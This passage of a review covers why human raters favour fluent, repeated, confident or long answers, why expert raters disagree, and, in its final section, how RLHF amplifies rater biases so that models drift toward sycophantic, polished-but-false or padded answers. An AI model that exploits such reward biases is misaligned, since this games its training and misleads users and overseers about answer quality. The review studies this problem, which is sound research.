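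In a 2009 review, *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation*, Alter and Oppenheimer argue that many kinds of ease, from legible type to simple words, affect judgments in much the same way. If so, smooth prose could make a long answer seem truer, just as blue type did for a sentence. But the evidence about wording is uncertain. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people judge concretely worded statements true more often than abstract ones. When Henderson and two colleagues repeated the experiment with larger samples, they found much smaller effects, which may be zero. The evidence about wording matters more for long answers than the result with coloured type, because competing answers differ in wording but usually appear in the same type.

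The evidence is weaker for a related claim, that difficulty makes people reason more carefully, which would suggest making answers harder to read to reduce careless rating. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) reported this effect. In one of their four experiments, 40 students answered three trick questions, including the well-known one about the price of a bat and a ball. Ninety percent of those who read the questions in ordinary type made at least one mistake, compared with 35 percent of those who read them in faint, small type. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read type made people slightly slower but had no effect on the number of correct solutions.

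### Claims that people have met before

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and it has a larger effect on judged truth than colour does. In 1977, Hasher and colleagues showed people 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session, and people rated these as more valid than the new ones. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found an average d of about 0.49, so a repeated statement should seem truer than a new one about 64 percent of the time. *The trajectory of truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found the effect immediately and after a day, a week and a month, though it shrank as the delay grew.

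One might expect this to happen only when people don't know the answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found otherwise in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*. Repetition made false statements more believable even when they contradicted something people knew, such as the claim that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots. To explain this, they compared two models of how a reader reaches a verdict. Let K be the probability that she retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that a feeling of ease decides the matter, and G the probability that she guesses "true" when she has neither to go on. If knowledge comes first, she will call a false statement true with probability

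(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If ease comes first, she consults her knowledge only when the statement does not feel easy, and the probability is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that repetition raises F from 0.10 to 0.25 and that G is 0.5. When the reader knows nothing about the subject (K = 0), both models predict that repetition will make her 7.5 percentage points more likely to believe the statement. When K is 0.9, repetition adds less than 1 point in the model where knowledge comes first, and about 14 points in the model where ease comes first.

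Fazio and colleagues found that the model in which people rely on ease before knowledge fitted their data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this with a revised model in which knowledge comes first, but people find it harder to use it to reject a false statement than to accept a true one. The two models fitted seven existing data sets about equally well. In a new experiment with 198 people, repetition had its smallest effect on wildly implausible falsehoods (d = 0.17), a larger one on plausible falsehoods (0.25), and the largest on true statements (0.37). This fits the knowledge-first model. In a second experiment, some statements followed a hint, such as a reminder that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. The hints made people much better at telling true from false but did not shrink the effect of repetition, which is harder to reconcile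 with the knowledge-first model.

The difference matters for an expert rating answers in her own field. If she consults her knowledge first, it will mostly protect her from a familiar-sounding falsehood, provided she thinks of the right fact. If she relies on ease first, she could accept the falsehood without consulting what she knows. Either way, she has no such protection on points she doesn't know about. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that judging a statement's accuracy on first reading protected people from the effect later, but only if they had the knowledge to judge it.

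Repetition could affect ratings of long answers in two ways. An answer may make the same false claim in its introduction and summary, and a rater who reads many answers may see the same popular misconception in several of them. Both effects are inferred from experiments with isolated statements. They would also be hard to detect from raters' written reasons, because people underestimate how much repetition affects them (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025).

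### Confident advisers

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as evidence of knowledge. Thomas and McFadyen (1995) analysed it with game theory in *The Confidence Heuristic*. Two people want to reach the best joint decision, and each knows something the other doesn't. The analysis assumes that both express only as much confidence as they feel. They can then follow whoever sounds surer, and they will usually make the choice that has the better evidence behind it without having to go through all the evidence together.

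In three experiments, Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students read forecasts from two fictional financial advisers about whether stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning his stated probabilities roughly matched how often he was right. The other gave more extreme probabilities than his record justified. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought he knew more. In the third experiment, his confidence also distorted their estimates of how many correct forecasts he had made.

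However, people can find overconfident speakers less credible when an error is obvious. The Psychologist describes a study in which people judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the more confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about something they had done earlier that day, people found the less confident one more credible. The study, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), concludes that people consider whether a speaker's confidence was justified. In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume confidence is a valid cue only until they get evidence about the speaker's record.

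Judging speakers by how well their confidence matches their accuracy takes some effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that adults gave lower ratings to speakers whose confidence did not match their accuracy, but children of five and six did not. Adults were also worse at using this information when they had to do a second task at the same time. A rater comparing two long answers in a minute or two could have the same trouble.

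Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tried to reconcile these results by varying how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, saw an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. Confident advisers said they were 85 to 100 percent sure and hesitant ones 25 to 35 percent, and the researchers varied their accuracy separately. They measured an adviser's influence as

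influence = |final guess − first guess| / |adviser's estimate − first guess|

If someone first guesses 160 pounds, hears 200 from the adviser and settles on 190, they have moved 30 of the 40 pounds toward the adviser's estimate, so the adviser's influence is 0.75. In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. They then rated inaccurate advisers who had sounded confident as less credible (2.23 out of 5) than inaccurate advisers who had sounded hesitant (2.84). In the second study, which had 377 participants, some learned for free how accurate their adviser was, some never learned, and some had to pay to find out. The table gives the advisers' average influence.

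| Information about accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When participants had no information about accuracy, advisers who were always wrong influenced them as much as advisers who were always right. When participants could buy that information for one lottery ticket, 53 percent of those with a hesitant adviser did so at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident one. Confidence made advice more persuasive and made people less likely to discover that it was bad. Declining to buy the information may have been reasonable, since participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph and the information arrived too late to help with the current guess.

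Raters of long answers are usually in a similar position to the people who had no information or had to pay for it. Nobody tells them after each choice which claims were false, and checking takes time. The experiments on tone and hedges described earlier show that confident wording also sways people reading AI answers. It is less certain whether raters would turn against an assertive model after seeing several of its errors exposed, although people in the game run by Zhou and colleagues played worse for a while after a run of confident mistakes.

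According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems to justify certainty. Because people respond to confidence differently, researchers have another reason to distrust an average across all raters.

### Counting arguments instead of reading them

Readers can also use length as a shortcut. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave 168 undergraduates either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for introducing a compulsory exam. Students who did not expect the exam to affect them agreed more after reading nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Quality mattered much more to students who thought they might have to take the exam. A crowd worker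 rating an answer to a stranger's question has about as little at stake as the uninvolved students.

Irrelevant detail can have a similar effect. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant facts about the brain to explanations of psychological findings. The facts made the explanations more satisfying to novices and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Because the added facts also made the explanations longer, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested length and neuroscience separately with 322 people, and found that each independently made an explanation more satisfying. The task was closer to rating a long answer than the one in the exam experiment, because people were judging explanations, although each was only a short passage. Michael and colleagues (2013) combined ten experiments with nearly 2,000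 people and found that a picture of a brain had little or no effect on how convincing an article was, contrary to earlier reports by other researchers.

Counting arguments saves effort, and so does going by tone or layout. A rater has reason to check a claim when

(chance that checking changes her choice) × (value to her of choosing correctly) > cost of checking

At the pay in the study by Hosking and colleagues, a rater who spent ten minutes checking would have lost about £2.17 in earnings, or seven times the fee for a pair. If nothing happens to a rater who chooses wrongly, the left side of the inequality is close to zero, and a sensible rater will go by whatever is quick to see. On this account, she skips the check because she has decided it isn't worth ten minutes, not because she has a mistaken belief about long or confident answers.

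### One impression for every quality

The halo effect is the influence of a general impression on judgments of separate qualities. Thorndike named the problem in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on different traits correlated too closely to be believable. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) produced the effect by showing students an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. The students did not realise that how much they liked him had shaped these ratings, and some thought their opinions of these traits had shaped how much they liked him.

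A halo effect would explain why raters found a guide to cleaning windows less factual when it appeared under a question about gin. The effect can lower a rating as well as raise it, so an answer with awkward sentences may lose marks for accuracy even when every claim is true.

### When is it reasonable to trust the cue?

A cue is useful to the extent that it appears more often with true claims than with false ones. After hearing a confident claim, a listener should revise the odds that it is true as follows:

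new odds = old odds × P(sounds confident if right) / P(sounds confident if wrong)

Suppose a mechanic sounds sure of himself 80 percent of the time when he is right and 40 percent of the time when he is wrong (the figures are invented). He is twice as likely to sound sure when he is right, so a customer who began with even odds should, on hearing him sound sure, think there is a 67 percent chance that he is right. A customer who relies on this cue without checking the engine is behaving sensibly. But suppose a language model sounds sure 95 percent of the time whether it is right or wrong. Its confidence should not change a reader's estimate of whether it is right.

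The same reasoning applies to fluency and length. A person who understands a subject can usually explain it more clearly, and give more reasons, than someone who doesn't. Most people can't write a page of orderly prose about actor-critic methods without having studied them, so such a page is decent evidence that the writer has. A language model can easily produce one whether or not its claims are true, so readers who learned these cues from human writers will tend to overrate the model's answer. The cues may still be useful if a model writes more coherently about subjects it handles well, but raters would have to learn how strong that relationship is for each model.

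People can learn to rely less on fluency if they find out when they were wrong. *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2021) describes earlier work showing that people can even come to treat fluency as a sign of falsehood. Ordinary preference judgments give raters no such feedback.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Any of these mechanisms could explain a vote for a polished but false answer. To tell them apart, researchers would need to vary something that affects one more than the others. The predictions in the table follow from the descriptions above.

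| Mechanism | Change | Prediction | Evidence from model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Show the same answer in clearer type | It seems truer | None from the legibility experiments, which used single sentences |
| Confidence heuristic | Reveal the writer's earlier confident errors | An assertive tone stops helping | Tone and hedges sway readers, but raters of long answers rarely see errors exposed |
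| Effort-saving | Pay for correct verdicts when checking is possible | Raters check more and catch more errors | Indirect, from comparisons of differently paid groups |
| Halo effect | Put the same claim in an answer with an unrelated flaw | The claim seems less accurate | The misplaced-response test by Hosking and colleagues |

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to work harder but doesn't make a familiar sentence feel less familiar, so it should reduce effort-saving more than it reduces the feeling that a statement is true. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this with 321 people recruited on a university campus. They read 60 statements for 1.5 seconds each, then judged whether those and 60 new ones were true. Half of the statements were true, such as "The first windmills were built in Persia", and half were false, such as "Adelaide is Australia's oldest city". One group gained 10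 cents for each correct judgment and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, a second group gained or lost 5 cents, and a third got no bonus.

People called 63.3 percent of the repeated statements true, compared with 50.7 percent of the new ones. Actual truth made much less difference, as they called 58.9 percent of the true statements true and 55.0 percent of the false ones. Those playing for 10 cents took longer over each verdict than those with no bonus (4.2 seconds against 3.8) but were no more accurate (52.1 percent correct against 52.5). With that accuracy, a person could expect to win about 50 cents of the possible €12. In an unplanned comparison, payment seemed to weaken the effect of repetition slightly, but the result was no longer significant once the researchers removed two people who had answered "false" to everything.

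So effort-saving is a poor explanation of the repetition effect, at least in this experiment, but it may still explain much of how people rate long answers. The participants knew little about the statements and could not look anything up, so trying harder could not have helped them much. A rater with a search engine can use extra effort to find evidence. But payment is not enough when checking is hard, since the specialists recruited by Huang and colleagues missed many planted errors even with part of their pay at stake.

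An experiment could test whether raters favor assertive answers to save effort or because the tone makes claims seem true. It would give raters the same false claim in an assertive and a cautious answer, pay only some of them for correct verdicts, and let only some of them search. If payment reduces the assertive answer's advantage only among raters who can search, they had mostly been saving effort. If the advantage remains even when well-paid raters have the evidence in front of them, the tone is making the claim seem true.

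## Is low agreement noise or a difference in priorities?

Two people who read the same long answers often prefer different ones, even when both are experts. One may have missed a false claim, misread the question or stopped paying attention. Or both may have read correctly but wanted different things from an answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" if researchers could remove it by fixing mistakes or clarifying instructions, and "signal" if it arises because raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience. It places tasks on a spectrum between the two.

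A simple model shows why votes alone can't separate them. Suppose a rater cares only about completeness and accuracy, and gives completeness a weight of w:

preference for A = w × (A's lead in completeness) + (1 − w) × (A's lead in accuracy)

Suppose a rater gives completeness a weight of w and accuracy a weight of 1 − w, and chooses Answer A if its weighted lead over Answer B is positive. In the Moon example, A explains how gravity slowed the rotation but makes a false claim about the visible surface, so suppose it leads by 2 points on completeness and trails by 1 on accuracy. A rater with w = 0.5 gets 0.5 and chooses A, while a rater with w = 0.2 gets −0.4 and chooses B, because they have different priorities. But a rater with w = 0.2 who overlooks the false claim sees no difference in accuracy, gets 0.4 and mistakenly chooses A. The data can't distinguish her vote from that of someone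 who noticed the false claim but thought the explanation mattered more.

If raters disagree mostly because they make mistakes, disagreement should shrink when they have more time, know the field and check claims, and they should often contradict themselves when they rate the same pair of answers again. If they disagree mostly because their priorities differ, disagreement should persist among careful experts, raters should repeat their own choices, and agreement should rise when they judge one quality at a time.

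None of these tests is decisive. A rater with a mistaken belief will repeat her mistake, so consistency rules out only momentary lapses. Judging one quality at a time may also reduce errors, because it makes raters look for them. And two careful people with the same priorities can choose differently if a vague question leads them to imagine different askers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists the material and the design of the task as sources of disagreement, alongside the raters.

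### Experts in their own fields

Xu and colleagues' experts should have made fairly few mistakes, since they evaluated answers to questions in their own field and had to report any factual errors they found. They still disagreed often. The table also gives each kappa as raw agreement, assuming that the experts chose the first and second answers equally often.

| Field | Experts | Fleiss' kappa | Implied raw agreement |
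|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Physics | 2 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Biology | 3 | 0.52 | 76% |
| History | 3 | 0.65 | 83% |

Each figure is based on only 20 pairs of answers. In economics, one different choice would have moved kappa by about 0.1, so the order of the fields means little.

Xu and colleagues argue that deciding how much each quality should count is highly subjective, so disagreement is not "a failure of one of the experts". They call it futile to judge overall quality in this way. Some of their examples support this view. The two physicists who disagreed about comparing sound to ocean waves had both noticed the comparison, but one minded it more.

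That claim is too strong as a general one, though. The expert who rejected a patient's answer about blood clots did not mention the mistake in GPT-3's answer, and the expert on baldness gave GPT-3 credit for a doubtful point about the sun. If a colleague had caught either problem and chosen differently, the two would have disagreed because one of them had missed it. Written reasons can show differences in priorities but not problems that both people overlooked, and Xu and colleagues did not check every answer independently.

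The experts agreed more when both answers came from Reddit users than when one came from GPT-3. If the Reddit pairs differed more in quality, either noise or different priorities would produce this pattern, because a small lapse or a small difference in how experts weigh criteria won't change a choice between a good answer and a bad one.

### Ranking research reports

Hwang and colleagues gave experts more to read and more time. They hired five people through Upwork at an average of $31 an hour, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science, and the fifth was a mathematician with experience of rating computer science texts. For each of 200 computer science questions, two experts read the same three reports, drawn from a pool of six systems, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. Each ranking took 45 to 50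 minutes and yielded three pairwise judgments. Experts who ranked the same reports agreed on 55.0 percent of the 600 pairs.

This agreement rate is further above chance than a comparison with coin tosses would suggest. The experts could also declare a tie, and two people picking at random among the three outcomes would agree about a third of the time.

Many of the disagreements were also about ties that only one expert declared. Hwang and colleagues probably gave these pairs full credit to reach 82.9 percent agreement, because half credit could not have raised agreement above 77.5 percent even if every disagreement had been of this kind. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in only about 17 percent of pairs. In another 28 percent, one expert gave one answer a better medal and the other declared a tie.

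Agreement also depended on which systems the experts compared. It was 55.3 percent for the two best systems and 73.1 percent for the best and the worst. Part of that gap results from the method, because Hwang and colleagues identified the best and worst systems from the experts' own rankings, and systems end up far apart in those rankings when experts agree about them.

### One quality at a time

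In two further rounds, the experts rated separate qualities of each report before ranking them all. They flagged irrelevant passages, scored from 1 to 5 how fully a report covered what they expected, and chose five to eight central claims to check against the citations. In the "near-expert" round, each of the four computer scientists picked five existing questions, preferably within their own field. In the "deep-expert" round, all five experts wrote five questions each on topics they knew very well.

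Only one expert judged each question, so these rounds can't show whether two experts agree more when they rate qualities separately. Hwang and colleagues instead compared the experts with a language model that scored the same qualities. The table shows how often the model's score for a quality picked the same winner as the expert's overall ranking, and how often it picked the same winner as the expert's rating of that quality.

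| Quality scored by the model | Near experts, overall ranking | Near experts, same quality | Deep experts, overall ranking | Deep experts, same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Completeness | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The biggest change was for completeness. Experts and the model often agreed about which report covered more, but that report was often not the expert's favourite. This is consistent with experts also weighing other things, although a completeness score should match a completeness rating better than it matches an overall ranking in any case.

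Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's rankings with that expert's own ratings. One expert tended to prefer reports they had rated highly for relevance and completeness. Another gave much more weight to citation recall and relevance. The researchers conclude that experts hold different ideas of a good answer. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because each expert ranked at most ten sets of reports in these rounds, and no two experts ranked the same set. An expert whose reports happened to differ mainly in their citations would appear to care most about citations.

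### Keep, switch or call it subjective

Hwang and colleagues then asked the experts to reconsider 151 disagreements with the model about whether a passage was relevant. These came from the ten questions in each round on which expert and model had differed most. The expert saw each passage again, with the model's reasoning when available, and could keep the original verdict, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective.

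In both rounds, experts kept their own verdict only 15 to 17 percent of the time. When they didn't, near experts were more likely to switch, and deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective (p = 0.004).

Experts who switch have admitted a mistake, or at least accepted a better argument, while those who call the matter subjective think both verdicts are reasonable. The results therefore suggest that disagreement comes more from error when experts are judging at the edge of their knowledge, and more from priorities when they know the topic well. But specialists may also find it easier to say "subjective" than to concede a point about their own research to a language model. The deep experts had also written the questions, so they knew exactly what they wanted to learn, and relevance depends on that. Two experts might also have settled their disagreements differently than an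 expert and a model did.

The other differences between near and deep experts are less certain. The model's overall score matched the rankings of near experts 65.0 percent of the time and those of deep experts 57.3 percent. The model matched near experts more often on citation recall and deep experts more often on relevance. Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference in citation recall to specialists' stricter expectations about how a claim should be supported. With only 60 pairs in one round and 75 in the other, chance could easily produce gaps of this size.

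### Rating the same answers twice

If disagreement came mainly from momentary lapses, people would disagree with themselves nearly as often as with each other. *SciArena* tested this with 400 pairs of long scientific answers, 100 from each of four areas. Researchers voted again on pairs they had judged at least two weeks earlier, and a second expert with a similar background judged the same pairs.

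| Area | Agreement with second expert | Agreement with own earlier vote |
|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 82% | 94% |
| Healthcare | 87% | 91% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 78% | 96% |
| Engineering | 82% | 93% |
| Average | 82% (kappa 0.76) | 94% (kappa 0.91) |

Suppose, to keep things simple, that there are two options and that each expert has a settled preference but occasionally votes against it. If all experts had the same settled preferences, they would agree with each other 94 percent of the time, as often as they agree with themselves. Let s be the share of pairs on which two experts' settled preferences match. Then

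0.82 = 0.94 × s + 0.06 × (1 − s)

and s is about 0.86. The experts had lasting differences on about 14 percent of pairs, and lapses alone would have produced only 6 of the 18 points of disagreement. The humanities and social sciences had both the most consistent voters and the least agreement between voters, which is hard to explain by carelessness.

This is the best evidence against momentary noise, but it leaves other explanations open. Some researchers may have remembered their earlier votes. A lasting disagreement can also come from a misconception that one person continues to hold, rather than from different priorities. People on *SciArena* usually vote on answers to their own questions, so the original voter knew what the question was for, while the second expert had to guess.

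Three members of the *SciArena* team also reviewed a sample of later votes from the wider research community. Of the 133 votes they felt able to judge, they considered 74 percent clearly reasonable, 17 percent acceptable though another choice could be justified, and 9 percent wrong. By this count, debatable votes were about twice as common as mistaken ones. However, the reviewers were assessing their own platform, and only one reviewer looked at each vote.

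People may be less consistent when they have to give a score. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were, then showed them some pairs again in the opposite order. They gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases. In the other eight, the score moved by no more than one point on a five-point scale. Rating similarity is a different task from choosing the better answer, but small shifts like these could turn a narrow preference into a tie.

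### How people read before they choose

Researchers can also watch how people reach their first judgment instead of asking for a second. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred a prompt and two chatbot responses, so that people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. They recruited 300 crowd workers to judge 1,000 pairs, with three workers per pair. The responses averaged about 136 words. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25.

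In 54 percent of trials, people reread something, most often the response they went on to choose. Rereading was more common among people who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among people who disagreed. Those who disagreed also read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315).

Slower readers agreed less, although they should have agreed more if haste caused most disagreement. This does not rule out error, because a difficult pair can both slow people down and divide them. The link between re-reading and agreement is also ambiguous. A second look may catch mistakes, or people may return to a response to confirm a choice that was already clear. To tell which, de Langis and colleagues would have had to require some people to re-read and compare their votes with everyone else's. The differences were also small, and people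 who agreed had read about the same share of the words as people who disagreed.

### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Together they contain about 22,000 pairs of responses to all kinds of requests, each judged by three to five people. Leaving out cases where everyone saw at most a slight difference, raters preferred different responses in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's. Kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In 11 and 15 percent of pairs, respectively, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

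The researchers read samples of these cases and sorted the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. The most relevant causes for long answers were these:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One question was whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither length is right for everyone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than mistakes, and that complexity, length or an unclear request influenced more than 75 percent of the disagreements.

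The figures probably understate how much errors in the responses contribute to disagreement. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the responses rather than asking the raters. A sevenfold difference in length is obvious, but a false claim takes work to find, so the researchers could have missed the same errors as the raters. Their own labels for the causes agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.58 and 0.59). Zhang and colleagues also point out that some errors are hard to detect and others matter more to some people than to others, so errors partly fit both explanations, noise and differing priorities.

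Their results change what an average preference for length might mean. If the longer answer wins 56 percent of votes, every voter could lean slightly towards longer answers, or 56 percent of voters could always want the longer one and 44 percent always the shorter one. A leaderboard would show the same number in both cases.

### Disagreements that have a right answer

Whether blood thinners dissolve clots is a factual question that evidence should settle, as Huang and colleagues' explanations did for nearly all of their planted errors. How much a beginner needs to know about clotting depends on the beginner and the purpose. The difference appears within a single task in Florescu and colleagues' ratings of definitions, where the two physics raters agreed much more on whether a definition contained an error than on how serious the error was.

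People can agree closely on a narrow factual question. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, judged whether a generated answer contained a particular fact from a reference answer. Their kappas were 0.83 and 0.85 on two sets of 80 examples, far above those for overall preferences. But the raters were the researchers themselves, who had written the instructions and spent about three minutes on each example, so they had other advantages over crowd workers besides the narrow question.

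Even experts sometimes disagree on narrow questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed about 61,000 judgments by 186 physicians of whether a chatbot's medical response met a single written criterion. At least one physician disagreed with the others in 22.5 percent of cases. Very little of this disagreement arose because some physicians were stricter overall, since a physician's identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in the judgments. Priorities could still matter if, for example, one physician was strict about emergencies and another about tone, because such differences would average out across each physician's judgments.

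Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group process had already labelled some conversations as lacking context or ambiguously worded, and others as medically uncertain. Physicians split in 28.0 percent of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, 13.4 percent of cases where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2 percent of cases without any uncertainty. They apparently agreed on how a response should handle an open medical question, but filled in an incomplete patient history in different ways. That is neither carelessness nor a clash of values, and it fits the unclear requests that Zhang and colleagues found. But these labels explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

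No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure lapses. They suspect lapses are common and cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. The researchers who voted on *SciArena* were far more consistent, even though their votes, unlike the diagnoses, had no right answer.

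### When raters agree on a mistake

Low agreement can even be a sign of improvement. Suppose that an answer contains an error and that each of two raters has an independent chance d of noticing it. The chance that they give the same verdict is

d² + (1 − d)²

If two raters each independently notice 5 percent of errors, they agree about 90 percent of the time, nearly always because both missed the error. If training raises that rate to 50 percent, agreement falls to 50 percent, although each rater now catches ten times as many errors. Agreement returns to about 90 percent only when each rater notices 95 percent of errors.

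Kappa corrects for this when raters miss errors independently, but not when the same surface feature misleads both. If two raters mark every hesitant answer as false and every assertive one as true, their kappa is 1 even if many of those verdicts are wrong. The crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues showed a similar tendency, catching far fewer of the errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones.

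Shared reading habits can have the same effect. The readers tracked by de Langis and colleagues mostly skipped words near the end of a response. In the biographies that Min and colleagues checked, facts near the end were wrong more often than those near the beginning. Two raters who both stop early can therefore agree on an answer because both missed the errors near its end.

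## What do these ratings teach a model trained on them?

A reward model learns only from which answer each rater chose. If raters make unrelated mistakes, most of them cancel out over thousands of votes. But when the same surface feature misleads many raters, their mistakes add up, and the reward model gives higher scores to answers with that feature.

### Why more raters don't cure a shared bias

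Suppose that one of two answers is really better, and that n raters vote independently, each with probability p of choosing it. For an odd number of raters, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n.

| Raters | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
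|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In the last column, a surface feature makes each rater correct slightly less than half the time, so adding more raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

A reward model can average over votes even when each pair has only one vote, because it learns from many similar pairs. Suppose that polished but false answers beat plain but true ones in 60 percent of votes. The training loss described earlier is then smallest when the polished answers score higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More votes would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't reverse it. If the true answers had won 60 percent of the votes instead, they would score higher by the same amount, so a reward model can learn the right order from very noisy votes.

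### What 70 percent agreement implies

Agreement between raters limits how accurate they can be. If every pair has one correct label and two raters make independent errors at the same rate, the formula from the previous section puts their agreement at p² + (1 − p)², where p is now each rater's chance of being right. Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With 70 percent agreement, each rater is right about 82 percent of the time. A perfect reward model would therefore match only 82 percent of individual votes. Raters who were each right only 18 percent of the time would also agree 70 percent of the time, so agreement alone can't rule out that possibility.

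This calculation fails when raters want different things. Suppose that 82 percent of people prefer a detailed answer and 18 percent a short one, and that nobody makes a mistake. Two people picked at random will again agree 70 percent of the time, but there is no single correct label, and a majority vote reflects only the larger group's preference. A reward model that gives each answer one score has the same limitation, because it can't score the detailed answer high for some readers and low for others.

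### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Training can turn a modest preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mathematically. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.) Their main result applies to any trait. In the simplest case, where all answers with the trait earn one reward and all others earn another, ideal training changes the odds of the trait as follows:

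new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Here β is the strength of the training, which is larger when the penalty for straying from the original model is smaller. Suppose half of a model's answers start out polished but false, the other half are plain but true, and the reward gap is the 0.41 from above. With β at 1, the share of polished answers rises to 60 percent, matching the raters' votes. With β at 5 it reaches 88 percent, and with β at 10, 98 percent. Training also amplifies differences in taste. If 82 percent of raters prefer detailed answers, a β of 3 makes 99 percent of answers detailed, leaving the other 18 percent of raters with almost no answers they like.

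Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers has a similar effect. If one answer in ten is padded and the reward model always scores padded answers higher, the highest-scoring of 64 answers will be padded 99.9 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁶⁴).

In experiments on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and predicted which way a model's behaviour would drift. Amplification also depends on the original model, because moderate training has little to amplify if the model almost never shows the trait.

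### Length in the early experiments

Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from human feedback came from longer answers in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained LLaMA 7B separately on comparisons collected for WebGPT, upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and dialogues with automatically generated preferences. Training on the WebGPT comparisons lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens.

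To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. On WebGPT's questions, only 2 percent of the total gain remained, compared with 53 percent on Stack Exchange and 27 percent for the dialogues. The 2 percent figure is uncertain because training had lengthened the answers so much that few old and new ones fell into the same band. In another run, a stronger penalty kept the average at 120 tokens, and 15 percent of the gain remained.

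Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT's questions, the resulting model beat the original 56 percent of the time, against 58 percent for a model trained in the usual way. Language models simulated the raters, so these results don't show what people would have preferred. Length alone doesn't explain the wins. The winning answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for straying from the original model ruled out repetitive filler and so encouraged more descriptive answers.

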